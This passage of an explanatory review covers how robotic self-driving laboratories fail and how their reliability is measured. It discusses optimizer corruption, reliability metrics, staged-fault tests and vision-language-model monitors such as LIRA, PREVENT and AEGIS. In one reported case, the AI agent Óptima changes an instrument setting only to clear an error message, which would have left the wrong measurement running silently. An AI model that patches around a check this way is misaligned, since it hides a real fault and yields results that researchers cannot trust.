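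The program detects only bubbles. Some pressure curves looked odd in other ways, and Gusev and colleagues suspect loose connections, empty solvent bottles or failing pumps. They would need more data, or deliberately created faults, to identify the causes.

### When the optimizer learns from a failed measurement

The damage from a bad reading depends partly on what the software does with it. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of this. Óptima is an AI agent that sets up and supervises experiments. A separate statistical program, the optimizer, usually chooses the next experiment by modeling the results so far.

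In one campaign, Óptima searched for a mixture of ethanol and a detergent whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle of 65 degrees. Three attempts failed, and the script recorded each as 180 degrees, the worst possible value. The first mixture required 60% ethanol, more than the equipment could prepare. The other two were feasible, with 30% to 36% ethanol, but a light behind the droplet had moved slightly, so the image software could no longer find the droplet's edge.

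The optimizer could not distinguish these cases from terrible mixtures. After the first false 180, its next eight suggestions all contained less than 20% ethanol. The two camera failures then made a promising region look bad because they affected mixtures close to the best ones found by then. A person in the laboratory traced the fault to the light but did not report this to Óptima.

When Óptima reviewed the results, it identified the false values as the problem. It started a new campaign from the 18 valid measurements, with a rule that the robot should retry a failed measurement up to twice and leave the result blank if it still failed. None of the five remaining runs failed, so the rule went untested. The best angle was 67.8 degrees, and Óptima concluded that 65 degrees could probably not be reached with those two ingredients.

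A second campaign used RoboChem-Flex, a relative of the RoboChem platform, to improve the yield of a light-driven reaction. The first run failed because the nuclear magnetic resonance instrument rejected a data collection time of 1.64 seconds. Óptima changed it to 1.6 seconds, which the instrument would accept. The operator then noticed that the request was for a hydrogen measurement instead of a fluorine measurement, and that 1.64 seconds was correct for fluorine. Óptima's change would have removed the error message but left the wrong measurement type in place. The instrument might then have reported a yield of zero for every sample, with no error to stop the run.

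After the settings were corrected, the first valid run also gave a yield of exactly zero. This time, at the operator's prompting, Óptima examined the raw spectrum, which showed a strong fluorine signal elsewhere but only noise where the product should have appeared. This supports a negative result, which the yield figure alone could not have confirmed.

Later, the platform rejected three readings because the product's peak in the spectrum was too broad. Under one set of conditions, the rejected reading gave a yield of 25%, and a repeat passed with 48.5%. Under another, two rejected readings gave 27% and 26% before a third passed with 45%. If the software had accepted the first readings, the optimizer would have received yields only about half as high for some of the best conditions it found.

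Óptima had advised against an automatic third attempt because it might pass by chance. It recommended abandoning those conditions or having an expert look at the spectra, but the operator asked for one more try. Both choices are defensible. Repeating a measurement until it passes can favor high values, and in both cases here the accepted yield was the highest of the attempts. Checking whether that happened would require repeating readings that passed the first time as well.

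Óptima was also set to stop after five zero yields in a row, a likely sign of a broken instrument. How well such a rule works depends on how often the chemistry itself gives zero. Óptima's campaign had only two zeros in 23 valid experiments, so a streak of five would have been a strong warning. In a human-directed campaign on the same reaction, 27 of 50 experiments gave zero. If those zeros had fallen at random, a streak of five would have been more likely than not, even with nothing broken.

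### Faults that look like chemistry

Some failures look like the effect the laboratory is trying to measure. *Navigating the path to autonomy* (Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues, 2026) describes several from a laboratory at Argonne that studies liquids for batteries. The researchers wanted to know how long certain charged molecules last in different solvents. The molecules are strongly colored, so the solution fades as they break down, and slower fading means a more stable mixture. Air also bleaches the molecules, so exposure to it can be mistaken for instability.

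In an early test, the researchers filled a plate of small wells in a sealed nitrogen chamber, covered it with film and carried it to an instrument outside. Control samples faded from the top down, showing that air was coming through the film. If the color had faded evenly, the researchers could have mistaken the leak for an unstable solvent. They moved the whole procedure into the nitrogen chamber. An earlier method had a similar problem because the needle left a hole in the vial's seal each time it took a sample. The researchers had to keep preparing fresh vials during the 500 injections they made over 50 days.

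The containers also caused problems. Most plastic plates are designed for biology, where the liquid is usually water. When Robertson and colleagues tested battery solvents in a polystyrene plate, one well turned black almost immediately and others did over the next ten days. In another test, solvent condensed on the plate's seal within two hours and distorted the light readings. In the most visible accident, a pipetting robot that was slightly out of line with the narrow wells picked up the entire plate and carried it along as it went to collect more liquid.

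Robertson and colleagues do not report how often these failures occurred. Their account is most useful for showing which checks to build in. Control samples revealed the air leak and simple trials by hand revealed the dissolving plates, both before the laboratory began its main search. An optimizer given the same data without those controls could not have detected the errors.

*Driving school for self-driving labs* (Snapp and Brown, 2023) draws on more than 25,000 experiments over two years with a system at Boston University that 3D-prints structures and tests their mechanical properties. Snapp and Brown advise against having software discard results just because they look wrong, since a result far from the model's prediction may be the exceptional material that the search is meant to find. They recommend plotting each new result against the prediction, among other charts, and examining any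 that are far from it. They base the decision to trust a result on evidence about how the experiment went, rather than on the result itself. Most of their advice concerns tuning the search, and they say little about broken hardware.

### Why failure records are scarce

These cases help to explain why there are so few records to study. When RABIT stops an arm before it hits a closed door, there is no accident to report. When a student frees a jammed rack from home, the experiment continues and the repair may be recorded only in a Slack message. Researchers also have little reason to publish a count of their own mistakes, and a paper about a successful search has limited room for unsuccessful runs. The worst damage in the accounts above is broken equipment, with no injuries or fires, but such accounts would be unlikely to include serious accidents.

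Silent failures are even harder to count because nothing flags them when they happen. Emerald's bubbles could be counted afterwards only because the company had kept the pressure curves. If it had stored only the final peaks, most of the affected runs would have looked like unaffected ones.

Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond FAIR Data*, tested how much of an instrument's history can be recovered from ordinary files. They used 118,298 records from 2023 to 2026, all from an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a very fine probe. The files show the time and settings of each measurement, but they do not include most failed operations or unsaved adjustments, or identify the probe. The researchers found 359 sharp changes in calibration, but could not tell whether someone had replaced the probe or only recalibrated it.

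Inconsistent records caused further losses, because operators named folders as they liked and Kalinin and colleagues could match only about a fifth of the records to a material. This makes it hard to compare faults even within one instrument's archive, let alone between laboratories. A change that looks like gradual wear may only mean that users had switched samples.

The files contain indirect evidence of failure. In sessions that people appear to have run by hand, the researchers looked for times when the operator imaged the same spot again with different settings. These retries made up 19% of the measurements and took 32% of the measuring time. The operator was presumably dissatisfied with the previous image each time, but the files do not record why.

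Kalinin and colleagues propose that instruments keep a full record of their use, including aborted measurements, retries, failed calibrations, warnings, repairs, room conditions and whether a person or a program was in control. Laboratories would keep operators' identities internally and use pseudonyms in shared records. If instruments also used common names for the same actions, several laboratories could combine their records. Kalinin and colleagues cite a case that suggests this would be useful. A group re-examined 8,470 robotic crystallization experiments and found that humidity affected the results, then ran 1,296 new experiments that confirmed the role of traces of water.

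Other kinds of robot already have longer operating records than robotic laboratories. Researchers at Tufts University analyzed more than 700 dives by Sentry, an autonomous underwater vehicle. A fault that affects 1% of dives should appear about seven times in a record of that length, which is enough to start looking for what the cases have in common. In 25 supervised experiments like those at the Hein Lab, a fault that affects 1% of runs would have a 78% chance of not appearing at all.

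### Counting failures against what?

Calculating a failure rate requires a count of attempts as well as failures. Robertson and colleagues describe one plate that a robot carried off, but how much that matters depends on whether it had filled ten plates by then or a thousand. Möller and colleagues give enough detail for a rough estimate. The RoboChem-Flex platform rejected three of 26 readings, or 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 30%. The interval assumes that the readings are independent, but two of the three rejections came from the same conditions, so the real uncertainty is greater.

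The abort rate in the microscope archive depends on whether it is calculated per record or per session. The archive contains 131 aborted operations, about 0.1% of all records. The records fall into 1,223 sessions, and if no session had more than one abort, about 11% of sessions had one. The per-session rate is more relevant to someone planning to leave the instrument unattended overnight. Some of the aborts may not be failures, since an operator can also stop a measurement after seeing enough.

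Kalinin and colleagues found that operators changed the microscope's settings less often as an abort approached. However, people make most of their adjustments at the start of a session, so the same decline would probably appear before any late event, including a successful finish. To tell whether the decline is a warning sign, the researchers say they would need to compare it with similar stages of sessions without an abort.

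Faults also depend heavily on what a laboratory does. Emerald's bubbles come from pumping liquids under pressure, and a laboratory that bakes powders has no reason to expect them. Argonne's plates dissolved because they held battery solvents, and the same plates work well with water. Pooling such records would produce an average failure rate that depended mostly on which laboratories contributed. A new laboratory can use the records to decide what to watch for, but it will have to count its own failures to learn how often they happen.

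## How reliability is reported for a whole laboratory

Even a laboratory that has counted its own failures has no agreed way to report how reliable it is. In North Carolina State University's *Do AI-driven Chemistry Labs Actually Work?*, the chemical engineer Milad Abolhasani complains that research teams define "autonomous" differently and report different parts of their work. In *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, Volk and Abolhasani (2024) ask every team to report the same seven measures. None is a failure rate, though several change when something breaks.

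Four of the seven measures mainly describe the scale and speed of the work. Throughput is the rate at which the laboratory prepares and measures samples. Material usage is the quantity of material each experiment consumes, including for cleaning, with hazardous and expensive materials listed separately. The accessible parameter space is the range of conditions that the equipment can produce and measure. Optimization efficiency compares the software's choice of experiments with a baseline such as random choice. Material usage also gives some indication of severity, because a critical failure is easier to contain when the equipment holds little hazardous material. The other three measures, which are degree of autonomy, operational lifetime and experimental precision, relate more to reliability.

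### How long a laboratory runs alone

Volk and Abolhasani grade autonomy by what people must do in regular operation. In a piecewise system, a person transfers results from the equipment to the algorithm and the algorithm's next choice back to the equipment. In a semi-closed-loop system, the equipment and algorithm communicate directly, but a person still does some steps, such as measuring a sample or resetting the equipment. A closed-loop system needs no human help in regular operation. A self-motivated system would also choose its own scientific goals, which no platform had done by 2024.

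A higher autonomy grade doesn't mean fewer failures. Volk and Abolhasani recommend piecewise operation for equipment that can't run for long, since a person can correct problems as they arise. Needing human repairs doesn't lower the grade either. Wu and colleagues place the A-Lab at level four, "high autonomy", on an established five-level scale modeled on the one for self-driving vehicles, although its robots need a graduate student's help when a rack jams at night.

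Operational lifetime is the time or number of samples for which a laboratory can keep working. It can be demonstrated or theoretical, and either kind can be given with or without human help. One of Volk and Abolhasani's reactors had a demonstrated unassisted lifetime of two days, because it used a chemical that degraded within that time. Its demonstrated assisted lifetime was up to a month, because with fresh supplies it could run that long without stopping or cleaning.

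*Autonomous nanoparticle synthesis by design* (Anker, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that ScatterLab, a portable robot that makes gold nanoparticles and analyzes them with a synchrotron's intense X-rays, made 7 samples in a row without help and 56 with help. The paper gives its theoretical unassisted lifetime as about 500 samples, when its 10-liter waste container would be full. ScatterLab would reach that number, about 70 times the 7 samples it made unassisted, only if nothing else stopped it first.

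A trouble-free sample took about 17 minutes, but the average with downtime was 44 minutes, a difference of roughly 25 hours over 56 samples. Throughput can also fall below its maximum without any failure. Volk and Abolhasani's reactor could take 1,200 measurements an hour but took about 100 in practice because the reactions were slow.

These counts can include failed runs, because ScatterLab's software records a run as completed unless an operator marks it as failed within ten seconds of the experiment ending. A silent failure in an unattended run therefore adds a sample to the total.

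Ginsburg, Hippe and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching*, propose a simpler measure, *time without human input*, which is the longest time an experiment ran without a person stepping in. They used a later version of Argonne's color-mixing experiment, with a robot added to refill the pigment reservoirs so that runs could last longer. The longest run mixed 128 colors one at a time and took 8 hours 12 minutes, with 5 hours 10 minutes spent mixing and 3 hours 2 minutes spent moving samples between instruments. This split shows where the laboratory could save time but doesn't measure how often it fails.

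Ginsburg and colleagues point out that time without human input depends on how long each action takes. A robot that moved at half the speed would score twice as high without being any more reliable. So they also count the commands that instruments complete without human help, 387 in this run. A command counts if the instrument carries out every action in it and reports success. In their experience, most failures occur while instruments receive and process commands. The count is a good test for those failures but a poor one for what ends up in the wells, because a robot with a clogged tip may still report success.

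Both numbers come from the best run, which makes them hard to interpret. The run ended because it had finished its 128 colors, so the laboratory might have kept going much longer. But the best of several runs can also make an unreliable laboratory look reliable. If one command in 200 failed at random, a run of 387 commands would finish without a failure only 14% of the time, but a laboratory that tried ten times would have a 79% chance of at least one such run. Volk and Abolhasani consider the average lifetime across trials more important than the maximum, and the average is the better measure here.

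A failure rate per sample would be more useful still, because readers could use it to estimate the chance that a run of any length finishes without an error, which they can't do from the longest run on record. Vescovi and colleagues cite error rates in materials experiments from one per 50 samples to one per 500. If errors are independent, a run of 128 samples would finish without an error about 8% of the time at the higher rate and 77% at the lower.

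### Repeatable results and useful ones

Experimental precision is how closely results agree when the laboratory repeats the same experiment, and it is usually reported as a standard deviation. Volk and Abolhasani warn that doing the repeats one after another can bias the estimate. They suggest running a randomly chosen experiment before each repeat, so that conditions resemble those of a real search. In their simulations, adding random error to the measurements made an optimizer's best result worse, and they argue that running more experiments often cannot make up for this error.

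An erratic pump would show up as poor precision, but a pump that always delivers 20% too little would not, because the repeats would agree closely even though they were all wrong. Precision therefore has to be combined with checks against a known sample, which Emerald Cloud Lab runs on its instruments.

A precise laboratory can still learn very little, if it keeps repeating experiments whose outcome is easy to predict. *Return on Experiment* (2026) proposes a measure of how much a laboratory learns for what it spends:

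RoE = Δ*I* / *C*.

Here Δ*I* is the information gained, measured as the reduction in the uncertainty of the model's predictions, and *C* is the cost, which includes time, reagents, money, environmental impact and computing. A laboratory can report a separate figure for each resource or combine them with stated weights. The measure is meant to credit experiments that reduce the model's uncertainty without improving the best result, which a count of successes such as the A-Lab's 36 of 57 cannot do.

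Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model predicts a reaction's yield across a range of reagent amounts. The average variance of its predictions is 100, which corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points. Two possible experiments each take two hours. The first tests an amount close to the current best, raises the best yield from 60% to 62%, and lowers the variance to 96, so its return is (100 − 96)/2, or 2 per hour. The second tests an amount far from any tried before, produces no product, and lowers the variance to 80, for a return of 10 per hour. The negative result has five times the return of the first experiment, although a chart of best yields would show only the first as progress.

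Now suppose the yield was zero because the robot dropped the vial. Many optimizers use a model called a Gaussian process. While its settings stay fixed, its variance depends on which amounts the laboratory tested, not on the yields it measured. The experiment with the dropped vial would therefore also score 10 per hour.

*Return on Experiment* includes two partial protections. Laboratories must first report whether the model is calibrated, for example whether about 90% of results fall within its 90% ranges. They can also measure Δ*I* as the improvement in predictions of results that the model hasn't used. A false zero would probably make those predictions worse, giving a negative return, but only if the results used for checking are sound.

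### What the robot can do

Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia assess the robots rather than the experiments. Their ADePT framework is named after the four abilities it scores. *Adaptability and learning* is how well a robot copes with new tasks and changed conditions. *Dexterity* is how well it handles delicate and varied objects. *Perception* covers sensing its surroundings and the state of the experiment, and *task complexity* covers long procedures that involve decisions.

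When published studies were scored, robots that mainly carry samples between instruments mostly scored low on adaptability and perception, while more recent robots tended to do better. A mismatch between abilities can point to likely failures. For example, a robot that takes on complex tasks with little perception has many chances to make errors and few ways to detect them. Recovery from failures can also lag behind task complexity. Several robots together can now carry out a 12-step X-ray diffraction procedure, but most systems that handle procedures this long still need a person to recover from a failure.

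The four scores describe ability, so they don't show how often a robot fails. A gripper with touch sensors may be able to detect a missing vial, but the scores don't show whether it does so nine times in ten or every time. Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia separately ask studies to report error rates for each step, variation within and between runs, and the types of failure with the outcome of each recovery. These data would be more useful for judging reliability than the scores.

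### One invented week

A hypothetical laboratory shows how the measures differ. It runs nonstop from Monday through Sunday, 168 hours in all, and makes one sample an hour.

At 2 a.m. on Tuesday a rack jams between samples. The robot stops and sends an alert, and a technician frees the rack at 8 a.m. At noon on Thursday a pipette becomes partly blocked and starts delivering 80 microliters instead of 100. Nobody notices, and the error affects every sample until a routine tip change at noon on Friday. At 6 p.m. on Saturday the gripper breaks a vial just before its contents are measured. The robot stops, and a technician clears away the glass and restarts it at 8 p.m.

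The laboratory worked for 160 hours and recorded 159 results, of which 24 were wrong. Its true success rate was therefore 135 out of 160, or 84%, compared with an apparent rate of 99.4% when all 159 results are counted as successes.

| Measure | Jammed rack | Blocked pipette | Broken vial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of autonomy | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Unassisted lifetime, time without human input | Ends a 26-hour stretch | No effect | Ends a 106-hour stretch |
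| Commands completed | Ends the count | No effect | Ends the count |
| Throughput | Six hours lost | No effect | Two hours and one sample lost |
| Precision | No effect | Depends on when the repeats take place | No effect |
| Return on Experiment | Higher cost | May count as information | Cost without information |
| ADePT scores | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Error rates with recovery outcomes | Recorded | Missing unless someone finds it later | Recorded |

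The laboratory's longest stretch without human input was 106 hours, from Tuesday morning to Saturday evening, which includes the entire day of bad samples. If a sensor had caught the blockage at once and a technician had fixed it within an hour, the laboratory would have had 158 sound results instead of 135, but its longest stretch without human input would have been halved to 53 hours.

Precision could reveal the blockage if the laboratory repeated a reference sample every few hours, since Thursday night's repeats would differ from Wednesday's. If it ran them all on Monday, or all on Thursday afternoon, the repeats would agree and the fault would stay hidden. Optimization efficiency could also fall, because the optimizer would learn from 24 wrong results, but a reader would probably attribute the drop to the algorithm. Volk and Abolhasani's other two measures, material usage and accessible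 parameter space, would hardly change.

Only the last measure in the table is much use for judging severity. By hours lost, the jam is three times as bad as the broken vial, even if the vial held the only sample of a compound. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) recommends that reports of throughput include the cost of failed attempts and retries. It also recommends reporting worst-case results, because a good average yield can hide rare but severe safety failures.

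Yang and colleagues list three things a reliable laboratory should do: detect failures promptly, keep them from corrupting later work, and recover predictably where possible. A laboratory could report each failure in those terms, which would give a better basis for comparison. In the invented week, the robot detected the jam immediately and lost no samples. It also detected the broken vial immediately, but the sample was lost. The blocked pipette corrupted 24 results and was still undetected on Sunday night, so it could be reported only after someone had found the fault.

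### How many papers report these figures

Published papers often omit even the basic measures. Volk and Abolhasani examined 17 studies and found that 71% gave no data on precision and 65% did not compare their algorithm with any other. None quantified the accessible parameter space. The sample is small and predates most of the work described here.

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed 111 studies and found that only 40% had tried to benchmark performance, by which they mean how quickly a laboratory learns. Their main measure, the acceleration factor, is the number of experiments a reference method such as random choice needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the laboratory needs. The median was 6. If researchers leave failed runs out of both counts, a laboratory that loses half its samples can have the same acceleration factor as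 one that loses none.

This emphasis on learning speed may be misplaced. Volk and Abolhasani call optimization efficiency probably the most important of their seven measures, but Chen and colleagues conclude that autonomous laboratories fail more often because the optimizer's decisions become unreliable under physical conditions than because the optimizer is slightly worse than it could be. They want shared datasets to include failures and costs, and papers to describe noise and drift.

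Nobody appears to have published a survey of how many papers report failure rates or human interventions. Volk and Abolhasani plotted unassisted lifetimes, but only for the studies that reported them. Return on Experiment and ADePT both date from early 2026, which is too recent for a useful count of the papers that have adopted them.

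## Failures staged on real equipment

A reliable robot gives researchers few failures to study. At the University of Liverpool, Zhou and colleagues had a mobile robot carry racks and vials between two stations for eight hours. It completed 600 pickups and insertions without a failure. To test LIRA, their program for detecting misplaced racks, the researchers had to push racks out of place by hand.

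When researchers stage a fault instead of searching a laboratory's archive for one, they know what went wrong and when, so they can count the faults that a detector missed. Tests on real equipment also include glare, clutter and clear liquids, which a simulation such as the one Wang and colleagues built for *LabRobFail* may leave out. But someone has to set up every trial, so most of the tests are small.

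### Racks and bottles in the wrong place

If a robot sets a rack down slightly crooked, the needle of the next instrument may miss the vial or break. LIRA therefore uses a small vision-language model to check a photograph of each rack or plate after the robot places it. If the object is out of place, the model outputs the direction of the error and whether the robot can correct it.

Zhou and colleagues trained the model on photographs from a set of 540. The photographs showed racks and plates in the right position, shifted in one of four directions, or rotated. Before this training, the model correctly identified whether an object was in place in 77.7% of test images, but it identified the direction correctly in only 25.5%. Training raised these figures to 97.9% and 96.8%. A conventional image classifier trained on the same photographs reached 86.3%.

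In the main test, the researchers moved racks and plates by hand 200 times at the stations of two real workflows. LIRA was correct in 195 cases (97.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 94% to 99%). Three of the five errors involved a nuclear magnetic resonance rack, which stands in front of a cluttered background, and the other two involved an X-ray diffraction plate.

The researchers describe all 200 cases as introduced errors, so the result doesn't show how often LIRA would raise a false alarm on a well-placed rack. The earlier test photographs did include well-placed racks, and the error rate in that test was about 2%. But one of the workflows checks 11 placements per run, so if 2% of good placements raised a false alarm, about a fifth of good runs would have at least one.

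In *A VLM-based Method for Visual Anomaly Detection in Robotic Scientific Laboratories*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose models that had not been trained on the laboratory they were monitoring. They collected 1,001 images of a robotic process for making silicone, 500 of which showed something wrong, such as a container missing from the shaking device. An image alone is often not enough to tell whether something is wrong. For example, an empty spot in a rack is normal after the robot has taken the test tube away, but abnormal if the robot is about to pick the tube up.

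The researchers therefore wrote four versions of the prompt. The shortest described only the experiment as a whole. Longer versions added the current step, then what to check, and finally what would count as abnormal. With the shortest prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, were both 41.6% accurate, below the 50% expected from guessing at random. With the longest, GPT-4o reached 79.2% and Qwen2.5-VL reached 61.4%.

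Lin and colleagues define the false positive rate as a share of normal images, but their reported rates for accuracy, false positives, misses and uncertain answers add up to 100%, so all of them must be shares of the whole test. Every figure is also a multiple of 1/101, which suggests that the researchers scored the models on 101 images rather than all 1,001. If so, GPT-4o with the longest prompt raised 17 false alarms and missed three faults. If about half of the images were normal, it raised false alarms on about a third of the normal ones, and Qwen2.5-VL did so on roughly seven in ten.

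Lin and colleagues also tried GPT-4o on a real transfer of a silicone bottle. It correctly answered that nothing was wrong, once before the transfer and once after. They staged no fault, so the trial did not test whether GPT-4o could detect one.

LIRA's model has half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and Qwen2.5-VL has 72 billion, so size doesn't explain LIRA's better results. The tasks differ, but the better results probably come mostly from training on photographs of the same racks and holders. A laboratory would need new photographs for each new kind of rack.

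### Spills, broken glass and people

A misplaced rack stays roughly where the camera is set to look, but a dropped vial can end up anywhere on the floor. For PREVENT, Veeramani and colleagues fitted the same type of mobile robot with two cameras and two gas sensors, and staged hazards in a workflow that prepares samples for X-ray diffraction. They put vials, gloves and spilled solvent in the robot's path, left vials uncapped or knocked over in a rack it was about to pick up, and scattered broken glass where it was about to set a rack down.

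The robot checks the floor and the air continuously as it drives, but inspects a workstation only once, before its arm moves. A screening model, trained mainly to recognize normal scenes, checks for anything unusual. If it detects something, the robot stops and a second model identifies the possible hazard. If the object is harmless, the robot carries on. Otherwise, it messages a researcher and waits for permission.

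Each component made mistakes when tested separately. The screening model was right in 96.7% of trials on the floor, 96% at the rack and 92% at the set-down point. Most of its errors involved small transparent objects or an uncapped vial in the slot farthest from the camera. The gas sensors were right in 88% to 90% of trials. Often, too little isopropanol evaporated to reach the alarm threshold.

The researchers then spent 54 runs testing the components, alone and in combination, on awkward cases such as a spill hidden under a sheet of paper or a glove that suddenly appeared in front of the robot. Single components mostly failed by missing hazards, while pairs tended to stop the robot when it could safely have continued. The full combination handled every case, and the researchers then used it for the 60 faultless runs described earlier.

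At the same error rates as before, the screening model alone would have had only about a 4% chance of making no mistakes in those 60 runs, so combining the components probably helps. The estimate for any one task is still imprecise because each task had only ten runs with a hazard. Detecting all ten hazards is compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%.

Without PREVENT, the robot failed in all 30 runs with a hazard, either by colliding with something or by handling labware that was unsafe to move. PREVENT's checks added about 9 seconds to a two-minute drive, 20 seconds to picking up a rack and 77 seconds to setting one down, which made that last step more than 50% longer.

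*Chemist Eye* monitors people and fire. Its developers recorded a colleague with and without a lab coat, and kneeling or crawling to imitate an accident, then replayed the recordings to avoid putting anyone at risk. With the best set of questions, a vision-language model recognized missing coats with 97.5% accuracy and possible accidents with 97%. When the model was asked only whether the person was prone, its accuracy was 78%. The developers chose the best questions using the same recordings, so accuracy on new recordings would probably be somewhat lower.

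The system also asks a model where to send the robots in an emergency. The developers report 95% success when the prompt listed only locations that other software had found to be safe. When it listed every location, the two models they tested found acceptable positions in 11 of 40 simulated fires, and sometimes sent a robot toward the fire. The developers conclude that *Chemist Eye* is not ready for full-scale use as a safety system.

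### Pipetting errors

Some of the most damaging faults leave no visible mess. *AEGIS* deals with the OT-2, a low-cost liquid-handling robot made by Opentrons and popular in university laboratories. More expensive machines measure the pressure in each pipette to check that liquid has gone in and out. The OT-2 has no pressure sensor, so if it draws up no liquid, it still moves on to the next well.

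*AEGIS* first looks for mistakes in the script, before the robot moves. A language model reads the code along with 22 rules for common biological tests. Under one rule, a pipette tip that has touched a DNA sample must not then touch the control that is supposed to contain no DNA. A script that breaks this rule can run without errors but still contaminate the control.

The developers planted one error in each of 13 scripts and mixed these with 11 scripts they believed to be correct. All five language models tested found every planted error. The models also correctly flagged two of the 11 other scripts, both from Opentrons' own tutorials, for reusing a tip when they shouldn't have. They wrongly flagged between one and three of the nine remaining scripts. Without the list of rules, they still found every planted error but wrongly flagged between three and eight of the nine.

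This detection rate is higher than RABIT's on planted programming mistakes at the Hein Lab, but the tests are not comparable. Each planted error in *AEGIS* broke exactly one of the rules the model was given. *AEGIS* therefore describes the test as a measure of rule coverage and does not claim that the system can find errors that no written rule covers.

The other half of *AEGIS* monitors the pipette with a webcam, which takes four images of the tip for each well: as it draws up liquid, on the way to the well, as it dispenses, and afterwards. A statistical program summarizes the sequences from normal wells, then scores each new sequence by how poorly that summary reproduces it. A high score suggests a fault. The developers train the program only on normal wells, so in principle it could detect faults they had not thought of.

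The developers tested the program on recordings of 36 planted faults and 10 normal wells, always using a plate that was new to the program. It flagged 23 of the faults (64%), but also six of the ten normal wells. The developers report an F1 score of 0.71. A program that flagged every well would have scored 0.88 on the same test, because most of the wells were faulty.

The scores are more informative than that comparison suggests. A randomly chosen faulty well scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one about 80% of the time. The difficulty is choosing a threshold that still works when the lighting or camera position changes. Scores shifted by a factor of about two between sessions on the same robot.

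In live use, the program therefore cannot stop the robot by itself. It sets its range of normal scores from the first six wells of each run. If a later well scores outside that range, the program passes it to a vision-language model, which decides whether to pause the robot. The developers also tried sending every well to the vision-language model. They planted one fault per run and repeated each condition five times.

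| Planted fault | Liquid | Caught when only unusual wells are checked | Caught when every well is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some liquid left in the tip | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Some liquid left in the tip | Yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Some liquid left in the tip | Water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| No liquid drawn up | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| No tip on the pipette | Red dye | 5 of 5 | Not tested |

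With only five runs, three catches are compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 23% to 88%. The failure with water was still probably not bad luck, because clear liquid in a clear tip is almost invisible from the side. Many other laboratory liquids look like water. The developers think a second camera looking down on the finished plate would help more than a sharper camera in the same place.

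Checking every well did not help when the pipette had drawn up nothing. After dispensing, a tip that never held liquid looks the same as one that emptied correctly, and the vision-language model tended to classify it as correctly emptied. The image taken on the way to the well shows the difference, and the statistical program detected it slightly more often. Checking every well also raises the estimated cost of a 96-well plate from $1.63 to $10.33.

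### From noticing a fault to repairing it

Of these systems, only LIRA tries to correct faults. The table leaves out *Chemist Eye*, which monitors people and fire rather than the experiment.

| Test | Faults identified | False alarms | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, misplaced racks and plates | 195 of 200 | Not measured | Pushes shifted objects back, calls a person for rotated ones |
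| Lin and colleagues, GPT-4o with the longest prompt | About 47 of 50 | About 17 of 50 | None in the image test |
| Veeramani and colleagues, spills and objects | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | Stops and waits for a person |
| *AEGIS*, errors in scripts | 15 of 15 | 1 to 3 of 9 | Reports the error before the run |
| *AEGIS*, recorded pipetting | 23 of 36 | 6 of 10 | None, as the wells were already finished |
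| *AEGIS*, live pipetting, unusual wells only | 14 of 25 | One false pause | Pauses the robot and alerts a person |

When LIRA detects that a rack has shifted, the arm pushes it slightly in the opposite direction to the error and takes another photograph. It repeats this until the position passes the model's check. A person has to correct rotated racks and any rack inside the two instruments where the arm has no room to work.

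Zhou and colleagues demonstrate the pushing on video but report no success rate for it. The robot never misplaced anything on its own during their tests, so it had no natural errors to correct. In their space review, Wang and colleagues therefore describe the 97.5% as a measure of inspection and reasoning, not of physical recovery, and the original study supports this reading. Even successfully pushing a rack back into its holder might not save the experiment, because a vial may already have spilled half its contents onto the bench.

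Automatic correction also makes false alarms more serious. A mark on the floor that PREVENT misclassifies as a spill delays the robot by a few minutes, but if LIRA misclassifies a well-placed rack as crooked, the arm may push it out of position.

Even a system that only pauses the robot has to do so in time. *AEGIS* took about 13 seconds on average to halt the robot after a failed dispense, because the OT-2 finishes its current operation first. That is soon enough if the robot changes tips after every well, but a robot that uses one tip for several wells may already have contaminated the next well.

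When a robot stops at night, the person who has to deal with the fault may be at home. Wu and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California tested whether people could make repairs by remote control. Six men with little experience of such work steered a robot arm with a 3D mouse, a knob that can be pushed, tilted and twisted, while watching through a camera on the arm's wrist.

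The researchers staged three faults. In the first, an automated transfer had stopped halfway, and the operator had to finish moving a vial from one holder to another. The second was a setup error in which a vial holder was missing, and the operator had to fetch it and put it in place. The third was a dropped vial. An attempt failed if the arm hit something, overreached, left its permitted area or pressed hard enough to trigger its safety stop.

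The participants made 86 attempts, 28 each at the interrupted transfer and the dropped vial and 30 at the setup error. They used two versions of the controls. When a single knob controlled every movement, they succeeded 70.5% of the time. When separate buttons controlled two of the rotations, they succeeded 80.4% of the time. The separate buttons raised success from 71% to 86% for the interrupted transfer, and by 6 and 22 points for the setup error and the dropped vial. (These gains average about 14 points, so Wu and colleagues must have calculated the overall figures, which differ by only 10, in some other way.)

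With about 43 attempts for each version, a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance. The evidence on speed is stronger. Successful repairs took 25.6 seconds less on average with the separate buttons (95% confidence interval 14.2 to 36.6 seconds). The p-value was 0.031, the lowest the test can give with six people, which means all six were faster on average. Wu and colleagues still call the study exploratory. They caution that the faults were simplified and that results from so few participants, most of them novices, can show trends but not support general conclusions.

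About a quarter of the attempts failed, which matters because a clumsy repair can cause a second accident. Practice seems to help a lot. In a separate experiment, eight people steered the arm around obstacles to line up its camera with a marker. Fewer than half succeeded on their first two attempts, but everyone succeeded on the sixth. Successful attempts took 77 seconds on average before the researchers demonstrated a route with intermediate stops, and 39 seconds afterwards. Some of that improvement must come from practice, because everyone attempted the task without guidance first.

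A laboratory whose robots seldom fail might therefore have to stage faults to keep its operators in practice. The operators in these trials also knew what had gone wrong and were already at the controls. The time for a real repair would include noticing the fault, working out its cause and finding someone who can steer the arm.

### The faults that nobody stages

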